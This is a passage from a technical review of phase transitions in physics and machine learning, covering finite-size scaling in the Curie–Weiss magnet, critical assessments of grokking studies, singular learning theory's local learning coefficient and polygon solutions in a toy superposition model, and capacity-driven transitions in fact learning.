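The switch is gradual in a finite magnet. With $T=1$ and $J=1.5$, the minima are near $\pm0.86$, and for weak fields the average magnetisation is about $0.86\tanh(0.86NB)$. It reaches 90% of 0.86 at a field of 0.017 in a magnet of 100 spins, and at 0.00017 in a magnet of 10,000.

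Like the Maxwell convention, this calculation assumes that the magnet settles into its deepest minimum. Under the delay convention, the magnet instead follows a metastable branch past $B=0$ to the fold line, which physicists call the spinodal. *Chains of Mean Field Models* (2011) traces this path.

### When spins act only on their neighbours

In most real magnets the interactions are local. *Curie-Weiss magnet* (2013) explains that approximating a spin's neighbours by the average spin becomes more accurate as the number of neighbours grows. With few neighbours, fluctuations matter, because one region can point up while the next points down.

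On a chain, where each spin has two neighbours, there is no transition at any positive temperature. Reversing a stretch of the chain takes the same energy however long the stretch is, so these reversals always destroy the order. A square lattice does have a continuous transition, but at only 57% of the temperature that the averaging approximation predicts. Below the critical temperature, the magnetisation grows as the one-eighth power of the distance from it, whereas the cusp gives a square root. The cusp therefore fails on a square lattice near the critical point, where Landau's expansion should work best. *Lee-Yang theory of the Curie-Weiss model and its rare fluctuations* (2020) notes that the mean-field result is correct near the critical point only in higher dimensions.

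Local interactions also remove the barrier between the two minima. A large magnet can have an average spin of zero by dividing into an upward region and a downward region, and only the boundary between them adds energy. This extra energy per spin vanishes as the magnet grows, so the free energy becomes flat where the Curie–Weiss model has a hump. A magnet in the less stable phase escapes once a droplet of the other phase reaches a certain size, which doesn't depend on the size of the magnet. Hysteresis can still occur, but it can end without a minimum vanishing.

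Neurons in a wide, fully connected layer are closer to the Curie–Weiss case, because each affects the others through the output they all contribute to. Theories of phase transitions in networks often rely on this.

### Testing for a transition in finite systems

Physicists can't simulate an infinite magnet, just as nobody can train an infinite network, so they use finite-size scaling, which examines how a change depends on the size of the system. Zhao asks deep learning researchers to do something similar, by choosing an order parameter that tracks an interpretable mechanism and testing whether its change sharpens as they vary data, width, regularisation or computation.

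The researcher first chooses a size variable and an order parameter. Increasing the size variable must make the system larger without changing what kind of system it is. These choices are easy for a magnet, where the size variable is the number of spins and the order parameter is the magnetisation.

The next step is to look for a crossing. The Binder cumulant summarises the shape of the distribution of $m$ over repeated samples:

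$$U_4 = 1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}$$

The angle brackets denote averages. In a large magnet without a field, $m$ follows a bell curve around zero above the critical temperature, and $U_4$ is 0. Below it, $m$ is close to $+m_0$ or $-m_0$, and $U_4$ is $2/3$. In larger magnets, $U_4$ is closer to these values on both sides of the critical temperature, so its curve is steeper. At the critical temperature, the Curie–Weiss distribution is proportional to $e^{-Nm^4/12}$. Changing $N$ stretches or squeezes this distribution without changing its shape, so $U_4$ is about 0.27 for every large $N$, and the curves for different sizes cross there.

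The researcher then checks whether fluctuations grow with size or level off. The usual measure is $N$ times the variance of $m$. In the Curie–Weiss model, this measure grows as $\sqrt N$ at the critical temperature, so it is ten times higher in a magnet with 100 times as many spins. At a temperature 10% above the critical one, it levels off at 11. If its maximum over the control variable levels off as $N$ grows, the change is a crossover.

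It makes sense to ask about the order of the transition only after these checks. At a first-order transition, repeated samples fall into two clusters that stay apart however large the system gets. The Binder cumulant $U_4$ may also become strongly negative. For instance, if one sample in ten has a value of $m_0$ and the rest are at zero, $U_4=-2.3$.

### Grokking, and a first-order theory of it

Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2022, in small networks that learned arithmetic. The standard task is modular addition, which means finding the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by a prime $p$. With $p=97$, for example, 60 and 50 give 13. There are $97^2=9{,}409$ pairs, and the network trains on a fraction $f$ of them. It soon memorises these, but often needs thousands more training steps to reach nearly 100% accuracy on the remaining pairs.

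Whether a network groks, and how soon, depends heavily on the fraction of pairs it trains on. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), one-layer transformers with $p=113$ grokked when they trained on 30 to 50% of the pairs, and they took longer with less data. So there are two changes to explain: the late rise during one training run, and the change from fractions at which networks don't learn the rule to fractions at which they do.

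The delay in grokking can vary continuously. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), multiplying the initial weights by a larger factor led smoothly from ordinary learning to grokking, with the data and architecture unchanged. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) reports that changing the initial scale eliminated the delay, although the networks then took longer to reach their final accuracy.

A first-order transition in the amount of data is the subject of Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. In one of their two examples, a network with a single hidden layer learns a function that depends on only one direction in the space of inputs. The order parameter $\Phi$ is the overlap between a hidden neuron's weights and that direction. If the inputs have $d$ dimensions, the probability of an overlap $\Phi$ is proportional to $e^{-d\hat S(\Phi)}$.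 So $\hat S$ plays the part of the free energy, and $d$ plays the part of the number of spins. The control variable is

$$u=\frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4dN}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $N$ is the number of hidden neurons, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in training, and $\sigma_a^2$ sets the size of the output weights.

When $u$ is small, the deepest minimum of $\hat S$ is at zero, and the neurons do not respond to the direction that matters. At about $u=30.2$, for the function studied, two minima near $\Phi=\pm1$ become as deep as the one at zero. Because $u$ grows as the square of $n$, a network at $u=10$ would need about 1.7 times as many examples to reach this point.

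The neurons don't all switch at that point. As some of them align with the target, the network's error shrinks, and so does the pressure on the others to align. The minima remain equally deep over a range of $u$ while the share of aligned neurons rises. Rubin and colleagues compare this to droplets forming in a vapour as its volume shrinks. They also calculate where the transition occurs in modular addition.

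The theory assumes a very wide network, inputs with very many dimensions, and training that includes random noise and continues until the weights reach equilibrium. Rubin and colleagues also replace sums over training examples with integrals. They acknowledge that this removes the gap between training and test performance, but show that the changes in the neurons also occur with finite data sets that do have a gap. Because the theory describes only equilibrium, it explains why useful features could appear abruptly as the amount of data increases, but not why a given network takes thousands of training steps to find them.

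*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds the missing delay. In this account, varying the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) produces first-order transitions, and a network that starts in a low-accuracy phase stays there until the noise of random batches pushes it over a barrier. Deliberately trapping networks reproduced hallmarks of grokking. Batch noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because networks also grok without random batches, as in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), where they trained on all their examples at every step.

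### Enlarging the task and keeping the network

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied finite-size scaling to modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. Their size variable is the prime $p$, and the control variable is the training fraction $f$. They used a two-layer transformer with an internal width of 128 and kept its architecture and training settings the same throughout.

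The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 seeds for each combination, for a total of 6,500 trained networks. The second covered six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 closely spaced fractions from 0.36 to 0.46, again with 50 seeds for each combination, which added 3,300 networks.

The order parameter measures how concentrated a network's internal activity is. Bi and colleagues gave each network pairs that it hadn't trained on, recorded its activations just before the output layer, and found the principal directions along which these activations varied. Then

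$$m=\ln\left(\frac{\text{share of the variance in the top five directions}}{\text{share in all the others}}\right)$$

The value of $m$ is 0 if the top five directions account for half the variance, 2.2 if they account for 90%, and 4.6 if they account for 99%. Earlier studies had found that networks solve modular addition with a few regular waves, called Fourier components, so a network that has learned the rule should have a high $m$. Bi and colleagues averaged $m$ over the last 40 measurements for each network.

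| | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Largest prime | 251 | 397 |
| Fraction at which the Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of growing fluctuations | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest Binder value, extrapolated to infinite $p$ | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The rise of $m$ with the training fraction was steeper for larger primes. The Binder curves crossed near the same training fraction, and the crossing point did not drift significantly as $p$ increased.

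Bi and colleagues compared two formulas for the height of the peak in the fluctuations. One was a power of $p$, which grows without limit, and the other was proportional to $1-e^{-bp}$, which levels off. Both have two adjustable numbers, so the AIC difference depends only on how well they fit. If each prime supplied one peak, the squared error of the levelling-off formula was about 2.4 times that of the power law in the first sweep and 16 times in the second.

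It remained unclear whether the transition was first-order or continuous. The negative Binder values at the two largest primes may be a sign of a first-order transition. But the values of $m$ across seeds formed a single cluster at those primes, and neither of two tests found two clusters at any setting in the second sweep. The networks that Zhao and colleagues trained did split into two groups by seed, but on a different addition task. Bi and colleagues also failed to measure the exponents of a continuous transition, since their estimates of one exponent ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes they compared.

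The single cluster is weaker evidence against the theory of Rubin and colleagues than it seems. In their mixed phase, one network contains both kinds of neuron. If the network is wide, runs with different seeds should have similar shares of each kind, so a quantity measured on the whole network would have only one cluster. A direct test would look for two clusters among the neurons.

### How strong is the evidence for a transition?

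Bi and colleagues chose $p$ as the size because increasing it enlarges the task without changing the model, whereas adding layers or parameters gives a different model each time. They concede that a network of fixed width would eventually become too small for the task.

The limit of 40,000 training steps is a more immediate problem. Each step used 512 examples. With 40% of the pairs used for training, a network has 1,123 examples when $p=53$ and 63,043 when $p=397$. In 40,000 steps, it makes more than 13,000 passes through the data for the smaller task, but only about 325 for the larger one. The last 40 measurements span just 1,000 steps, too few to tell whether a network has finished learning or is still on a long plateau. Some of the networks below the boundary might have learned the rule with more training.

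The choice to express the amount of data as a fraction $f$ of all pairs also matters. *Why Do You Grok?* offers some support for it by proving that networks whose weights barely move from their initial values need a constant fraction of the pairs, however large $p$ is. But a network that learns new features may need a smaller fraction. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that the critical fraction falls as $p$ increases. If so, curves plotted against $f$ would not keep crossing at the same place.

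The boundary also falls elsewhere in other experiments. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* used 20% of the pairs at $p=97$, because networks with more data generalised without the usual delay. These experiments differ from Bi's in architecture and training, so they don't refute the crossing, but they suggest that a fraction of about 0.4 is specific to one set-up rather than a general property of modular addition.

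The delay between memorising and generalising may also disappear for large tasks. In *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026), networks with $p=97$ already had a test accuracy of 76% when they finished memorising, compared with about 38% for primes from 23 to 41. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, a network with $p=401$ generalised immediately across a variety of weight decays. Bi's experiment may therefore show a boundary between learning the rule and failing to learn it that sharpens with size, without the late rise in test accuracy known as grokking.

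The zero of Bi's order parameter $m$ raises a subtler difficulty. A magnet looks the same when all its spins reverse, and this symmetry fixes the zero of its order parameter. Bi's $m$ is zero merely where five directions hold half the variance. Adding a constant to $m$ would change the Binder cumulant and could move the crossings. Bi and colleagues did test the number of directions, a related choice. Using three instead of five gave consistent crossings, while using ten weakened the contrast. They also kept only the crossings on what they call the dominant branch. An earlier analysis of the same first sweep put the crossing at 0.411 rather than 0.390.

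They also measure fluctuations differently from physicists, multiplying the variance of $m$ by the number of seeds, which is always 50, instead of by the size of the system. At the critical point of the Curie–Weiss model, the variance shrinks as the magnet grows, and only its product with $N$ increases. The standard scaling law for a continuous transition doesn't predict a variance that grows with $p$. The variance may grow because $m$ has no upper limit. If successful networks reach higher values on larger tasks, the spread between runs can widen even without a transition.

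The comparison excludes only a narrow kind of crossover. The growth of $1-e^{-bp}$ slows from the start, so the formula would fit badly if fluctuations first accelerated and then levelled off at $p=1{,}000$. On primes up to 397, a power law would fit those fluctuations better, even though they came from a crossover. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a simple alternative and not every possible crossover. Their results favour a transition over that alternative, but the largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest.

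### A delay that looks like a threshold

A second study, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), shows how easily a limit on training time can create an apparent boundary. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. In the networks studied, it rises during memorisation. Weight decay then reduces it, and grokking happens as it falls.

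When the networks trained freely, grokking seemed to happen only once the norm reached a particular value. With $p=59$, the norm at grokking was between 54.8 and 56.4 for every training fraction from 0.30 to 0.65. It also barely changed when the learning rate varied tenfold, as long as weight decay was strong enough. A researcher could reasonably conclude that a network can't generalise until its norm falls to about 55.

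Truong and colleagues tested this by intervening. After memorisation, they rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple $\rho$ of its usual value at grokking. The networks grokked anyway, at whatever norm they were held:

| Held norm, relative to the usual one | Median steps to grokking |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

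Up to $\rho=1.25$ the delay followed

$$T_{\text{grok}}\propto e^{\alpha\rho}$$

with $\alpha$ about 7.5, so each additional 10% of the usual norm roughly doubled it. The same exponent fitted four primes from 41 to 71. Rescaling alone didn't cause the delay, because networks held at $\rho=1$ grokked on about their normal schedule. A single rescaling that the researchers then released changed the grokking time by no more than about 15%.

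A threshold would make the delay infinite at some finite norm. An exponential is finite everywhere, and the delay measured at $\rho=1.30$ was even shorter than the exponential predicts. Truong and colleagues had concluded from an earlier experiment, limited to 20,000 steps, that a high norm prevents grokking. With 30,000 steps, at least 12 of the 16 networks at $\rho=1.30$ grokked. Under the exponential law, each tenfold increase in the step limit raises the apparent threshold by about 0.3 in $\rho$, whereas a genuine threshold would stop moving once the limit was large enough.

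There are exceptions. Networks with $p=31$ failed to grok within the budget when held at 0.85 of their usual norm, which suggests that a small network function needs some minimum norm. Truong and colleagues can't rule out an upper threshold at norms far above those they tried. On sparse parity, a task whose answer depends on a few bits among many, holding the norm high had no effect beyond that of weaker weight decay.

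These results don't contradict Bi's, because the two studies vary different quantities. Bi and colleagues changed the size of the task and the fraction of data and let the norm develop freely. In their main intervention, Truong and colleagues kept the task and the data the same and held the norm fixed. Similarly, the temperature at which water freezes is measured separately from the time a supercooled sample takes to freeze, and a smooth law for the time doesn't rule out a sharp freezing temperature.

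The delay law may not apply to Bi's transformer, which uses layer normalisation. This rescales the activations, so enlarging the earlier weights has little effect on the output. In Truong's experiments with such a network, no single weight norm controlled the timing. Without layer normalisation, the exponential law held again and was about twice as steep.

The warning about training budgets still applies. Repeating Bi's second sweep with ten times as many steps would show whether the curves still cross near 0.42. If the crossing moved to smaller fractions, the boundary would at least partly reflect the limit on training steps.

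### Other claims of criticality

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the weight norm differently, using its square as the order parameter for grokking at $p=97$ and training time as the control variable. The fluctuations peak at epoch 118 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but test accuracy rises fastest at epoch 145. In a finite system, two such points can differ and still converge as the size grows, so results for a single prime can't settle whether they mark the same transition. Truong's intervention is a more serious problem, because a network whose norm is held fixed has the same norm before and after it groks, so the norm doesn't distinguish the two phases in that case.

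Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, did compare networks of different sizes. The method treats the gradient like stress in a model of earthquakes. A computer places the network's parameters on a random graph, marks the 10% with the largest gradients as active, and lets each active one pass 30% of its gradient to its neighbours. Parameters pushed above the threshold become active in turn, and the size $s$ of the avalanche is the total number of activations. Across six transformers with between 6,635 and 115,003 parameters, Wang fitted the largest avalanches to

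$$s_{\max}\propto N^{D}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. On modular addition, $D$ was 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after it. Wang interprets the passage through $D=1$ as a critical point.

Unlike a crossing of Binder curves, the passage of $D$ through 1 doesn't show that anything becomes sharper as networks grow, because $D$ is a single exponent fitted to all sizes together. The value 1 also isn't unique to criticality. The method always starts with a tenth of the parameters active, so avalanche size is expected to be proportional to $N$ by default, and Wang found that uncorrelated random gradients also give $D=1$. The measured exponents imply that avalanches per parameter were about 40% larger in the largest network than in the smallest before grokking, and about 20% smaller afterwards. That is evidence of a change in the gradients, and Wang reports that $D$ stayed above 1 in networks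 that failed to grok.

Wang's second task, XOR, provides weaker support. There $D$ rises through 1 instead of falling, which Wang takes as a sign that training on both tasks tends towards the same critical state. But XOR has only four possible inputs and no separate test set, so it cannot show delayed generalisation. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), a companion paper, warns that power-law fits to a single network's avalanche sizes are unreliable, because the sizes span less than a factor of about 30.

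*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) also uses parameter count as the size variable, comparing models with 0.82, 19 and 85 million parameters. It includes only three strengths of weight decay and ten seeds for each combination. The paper describes this as too little for a full finite-size analysis.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) keeps size fixed and follows one model design with 3.6 million parameters, trained with five seeds to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. Between epochs 230 and 250, several statistics of the output changed together. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different misspelled words peaked at about the same time and then fell.

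The paper treats the temporary increase in errors as a sign that the model crossed a barrier, as in a first-order transition. The increase may have a simpler explanation, which is that a model that starts to write longer words has many more ways to misspell them, since there are 676 strings of two letters and 17,576 of three. The agreement among the statistics is good evidence that the model's writing changed quickly, but a crossover would also produce this agreement. The paper leaves finite-size scaling to future work. A first test would be to train the same design at several sizes and see whether the window of about 20 epochs becomes narrower relative to the time at which it occurs.

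## When one solution overtakes another: phase transitions in Bayesian learning

Rubin and colleagues calculated which weights are most probable once noisy training has reached equilibrium, and found a jump as the amount of data grows. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which includes a related calculation for Bayesian learning. This idealised procedure starts with a probability for every possible setting of a network's parameters and revises these probabilities as data arrive, without any training steps. The control variable is the number of training examples, $n$.

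### The posterior and the volume around a minimum

After $n$ examples, the probability density of a parameter setting $w$ is

$$p(w\mid D_n)\;\propto\;\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}$$

Here $D_n$ is the data, $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on the data, and $\varphi$ is the prior, the density before any data arrive. The revised density is the posterior. Suppose two settings have the same prior density, but one has an average loss 0.02 lower than the other. The setting with the lower loss is about 7 times as probable as the other after 100 examples and about 500 million times as probable after 1,000.

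The probability of a whole region also depends on how many good settings it contains, so a narrow valley can have a lower floor than a wide one and still hold less probability.

Classical statistics estimates the size of a valley from its curvature, on the assumption that the valley is a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks violate this assumption. In the network with two weights, whose output is $w_1w_2$ times the input, doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$ changes nothing. The minima form a curve, and the curvature along it is zero. The classical formula divides by the product of the curvatures, so it fails here, as Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, point out. (Minima like these also cause difficulties for catastrophe theory.)

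Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted a measure of Watanabe's that still works. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\epsilon$,

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

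| Loss near the minimum | $\lambda$ | Shrinkage of the volume when $\epsilon$ falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 1 | 10,000-fold |
| $\tfrac12(1-w_1w_2)^2$ | 1/2 | 100-fold |
| $w_1^2w_2^4$ | 1/4 | 10-fold |

A bowl with $d$ parameters has $\lambda=d/2$, and each completely flat direction lowers $\lambda$ by $1/2$. The last example has an even lower value because its loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance from the line $w_2=0$. Researchers treat $\lambda$ as a measure of complexity because halving a small tolerance $\epsilon$ takes about $\lambda$ more bits of precision in the parameters.

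### Where the logarithm comes from

The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total weight in the posterior, before normalisation. Only settings within about $1/n$ of the region's lowest loss $L$ contribute much to the total, because the factor $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ makes the others negligible. These settings occupy a volume proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, so the total is proportional to $e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$. Taking minus the natural logarithm gives

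$$F \approx nL+\lambda\log n + c$$

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple solution with a higher loss can be the most probable when data are scarce and lose its place to a more complex one later. If the two losses differ by $\Delta L$ and the two coefficients by $\Delta\lambda$, and the constants are equal, the switch happens at

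$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}$$

Both minima exist before and after the switch, so this is neither a fold nor a loss of stability.

### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested this formula on a network small enough for exact calculation. Elhage and colleagues had introduced the model in 2022 to study superposition, which means storing more features than a network has dimensions. The network squeezes six numbers into two and then tries to rebuild them:

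$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Wx+b)$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each example has one non-zero feature, with a random value between 0 and 1. The matrix $W$ has two numbers for each feature, so each feature can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. At many of the solutions, the tips of the arrows are the corners of a regular polygon.

In the 5-gon, five arrows form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth feature. In the 6-gon, all six features have an arrow, but the arrows are closer together. When one feature has the value 1, the network wrongly outputs 0.25 for each neighbouring feature, compared with 0.14 in the 5-gon.

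| | 5-gon | 6-gon |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 18 | 18 |
| Flat directions | 4 | 1 |
| $\lambda$ | 7 | 8.5 |
| Loss | 0.06874 | 0.04819 |

Rotating all the arrows together changes nothing, so both solutions have one flat direction. The 5-gon has three more, because the unused arrow and its bias (its entry in $b$) can vary within limits. $\lambda$ is half the number of directions that are not flat.

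The differences are therefore $\Delta\lambda=1.5$ and $\Delta L=0.02055$, and the switch should come near $n=445$. But this treats the tabulated loss as the $L$ in the free-energy formula, and the paper's own definitions don't support that. Its probability model is

$$p(x\mid w)\propto e^{-\frac12\lVert x-f(x,w)\rVert^2}$$

so the loss that belongs in the formula is half the squared error. The tabulated loss is the full squared error. One can check this from the 5-gon: ignoring a feature costs an average of $1/3$ on a sixth of the examples, or 0.0556, and this already accounts for most of the 0.06874. With half the loss difference, the switch moves to about $n=1{,}010$.

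Constant terms in the free energy also matter. The prior is a bell curve around zero, so it makes the longer arrows of the 6-gon less probable and adds 2.75 to the 6-gon's free energy relative to the 5-gon's.

| Predicted switch | Tabulated loss | Half the tabulated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Without constants | 445 | 1,010 |
| With the prior's contribution | 601 | about 1,320 |

Chen and colleagues used the tabulated loss and the prior's contribution to calculate that the 6-gon should overtake the 5-gon at $n = 601$ examples. They then drew random samples from the posterior at different values of $n$, using ten data sets for each value. The most common solution changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples.

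This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the paper describes the sampler as using the probability model with the factor of one half, for which the same calculation gives about 1,320. Either the sampling code omitted the factor, or the remaining constants differ by about 6 in favour of the 6-gon. The second is possible, because Chen and colleagues concede that these constants aren't well understood. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how fast a volume shrinks but doesn't determine its size. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a way to estimate such a volume, which might help here.

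The order of the solutions is better supported than the critical number. With five features, the samples switched from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, as the theory predicts. With four features, where the 4-gon has zero loss, the theory predicts no switch and the samples showed none.

The switch is also gradual. According to the formula that gives 601, the 6-gon's share of the two solutions rises from 14% at 500 examples to 86% at 700. For a given critical $n$, the range of $n$ over which the switch happens is inversely proportional to $\Delta\lambda$. A phase transition in the strict sense would therefore need a series of ever larger networks in which $\Delta\lambda$ grows without limit. Networks with four, five and six features are too few to test whether it does.

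### Gradient descent does not compare distant solutions

The free-energy calculation compares two regions however far apart they are, as the Maxwell convention does with two minima. Gradient descent moves in small steps and can stay near one solution when a distant one is better. Chen and colleagues never saw training pass from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, even with 1,000 examples, a size at which their sampler produced mostly 6-gons. The sampler itself got stuck when they raised $n$ to 4,000. Most of its runs began near a variant of the 5-gon and rarely left it, so the proportions of each solution in the samples mainly reflected the starting points.

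Training did jump between other solutions. In one set of experiments, the researchers started 30 runs near a 4-gon, and a minority jumped. In another, they started 400 runs from posterior samples drawn at $n=100$. The loss levelled off at the values calculated for the polygons and their variants, and each sudden drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated $\lambda$. The researchers call this pattern "opposing staircases".

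To estimate $\lambda$, a computer lets a copy of the network wander under random noise, with a pull back towards its starting point $w^*$, and records how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\left(\overline{L_n(w)}-L_n(w^*)\right)$$

In a flat region the loss rises little, so the estimate is low. Lau and colleagues checked the method on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true value of $\lambda$ is known. The method is less reliable at very flat points. Some estimates for the 4-gons were negative, which is impossible for $\lambda$, though they were still in the right order.

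Chen and colleagues propose that every jump in training has a "Bayesian antecedent". If training jumps from solution A to solution B, there should be some number of examples at which B overtakes A in the posterior. They don't claim the converse, that every such overtaking has a matching jump in training, and the missing jump from the 5-gon to the 6-gon would contradict it. For one observed jump, from a 4-gon variant to the 5-gon, they calculate that the 5-gon overtakes the variant at about 380 examples. The training set had 1,000 examples throughout, so the run never crossed that number. The hypothesis limits which jumps can happen but doesn't predict when they happen.

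It can fail, however, if the constants are equal and a jump lowers both the loss and $\lambda$, because B then has the lower free energy at every $n$ and there is no switch. None of the observed jumps lowered the estimated $\lambda$. When the researchers included the constants, they found antecedents for all but two of the jumps. The analysis was inconclusive for those two, which were both between variants of the 4-gon at low $n$.

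Rising complexity is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because theories of saddle escape predict it too. Deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns first and add weaker ones later, so their loss falls as their complexity rises. A better test would look for cases where the two explanations make different predictions.

### Tests on language models and other networks

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated $\lambda$ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They marked a boundary between stages wherever the estimate levelled off. In the first 900 steps the model learned which token tends to follow which, and by step 6,500 it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens. Heads that attend to the preceding token formed next, and induction heads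 formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth stage, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists that stage's main changes as undetermined. Runs with other seeds gave similar stages.

These stages show that $\lambda$ responds to changes inside a language model. They don't fit the opposing staircases neatly, because the estimate of $\lambda$ fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. It also fell for a long period in a second transformer, which learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. During that period, performance on typical inputs kept improving while many weights shrank to zero. If this counts as a jump between solutions, the later solution had both lower loss and lower complexity, so under the simple formula the earlier one would never have been preferred. Hoogland and colleagues say that explaining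 such stages is an open problem, and they present the link to Bayesian transitions as an analogy.

Measurements of sharpness can't settle the question, because a network can become less sharp and more complex at once. A valley with one steep direction and one flat direction has $\lambda=1/2$, while a shallow bowl in two dimensions has $\lambda=1$. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that language models move from sharper to flatter regions early in training, but $\lambda$ could still increase during that move.

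Grokking may be a clearer exception. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) describe it as a move from a memorising solution to a generalising one with a lower $\lambda$, when both have almost no training loss. If their losses and constants were equal, the generalising solution would be more probable at every $n$, so a Bayesian switch would not explain the jump. In their account, $\lambda$ ranks the two solutions, and training dynamics determine when the network moves between them.

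One way to model the timing of a transition is to treat the free energy as a barrier, so that the waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier's height. Lakkapragada (2025) tested this idea on grokking and the toy model of superposition in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. In these and other experiments on $\lambda$, some results followed known scaling laws and others deviated from the theory.

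*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) gives a Bayesian theory of how copy heads, which copy earlier tokens, emerge. Its predictions agreed with ordinary training only after the researchers discarded runs that were stuck in inferior minima. Discarding them removes the cases in which local descent fails to reach the global optimum.

The opposing staircases have also appeared in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese on a grid. In about a third of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed for the top-left region by a fixed route, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change its shortfall in reward dropped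 sharply and the estimated $\lambda$ rose. Elliott and colleagues say that the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its link to ordinary training is conjectural.

Researchers obtained most of this evidence after training had ended, by matching changes in $\lambda$ to known events. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet used $\lambda$ to predict a transition before it happened.

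### Facts competing for capacity

The best solution can also change with the size of the model or the mixture of its data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, by Gu and colleagues, explains why a model can suddenly start learning biographies by treating the model as having limited capacity.

Suppose a model can store $M$ bits, of which it uses $m$ for facts from the biographies and the rest for ordinary web text. Let $r$ be the biographies' share of the training data, $p$ the frequency of each fact within them, and $H$ the number of bits needed for all the facts. If the loss on web text follows a power law, the total loss is

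$$r\,p\,(H-m)+(1-r)\,A\,(M-m)^{-\alpha}+\text{constant}$$

Each bit spent on facts lowers the loss by the same amount, $rp$. Each additional bit spent on web text lowers it by less than the one before. A small model therefore does best to spend everything on web text, even if it has room for all the facts. Facts become worth storing only when $M$ exceeds

$$M_0=\left(\frac{A\alpha(1-r)}{rp}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

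Beyond this size, the best use of every extra bit is to store facts until the model knows them all.

With a power law, the best allocation changes steeply but continuously, because $m=M-M_0$ between the two extremes, although Gu and colleagues say it can change discontinuously. Suppose all the facts would fill a tenth of the model, and it starts learning them at a share of 30%. With $\alpha=0.283$, the value fitted to web text, it would have learned them all at about 33%. The total loss also has only one minimum in $m$, which moves continuously from one extreme to the other, whereas the polygon model has two separate minima, and the transition occurs when the higher one becomes the lower.

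The experiments were too coarse to distinguish a steep rise from a step. Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing up to a share of 25% and improved steadily above 30%. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing at a share of 30% and about 80% at a share of 40%, with no measurement in between. The change also appeared in the loss on unseen text, so exact-match scoring didn't create it.

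The theory assumes that training lasts long enough to reach the best allocation. At a share of 20%, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. This makes too little training a less likely explanation, but the cause could still be a delay that grows very quickly as the share falls, rather than a true threshold. As the share fell below 40%, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew faster than in proportion to $1/r$, and eventually faster than an exponential fitted at higher shares.

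A more specific prediction is that the minimum frequency at which a fact must appear for a model to learn it should fall with model size $M$ as $M^{-(1+\alpha)}$, with $1+\alpha = 1.283$. Gu and colleagues trained models on 10,000 biographies that appeared at different frequencies and measured an exponent of 1.152. At the measured exponent, a tenfold increase in model size would lower the threshold 14-fold, compared with the predicted 19-fold.

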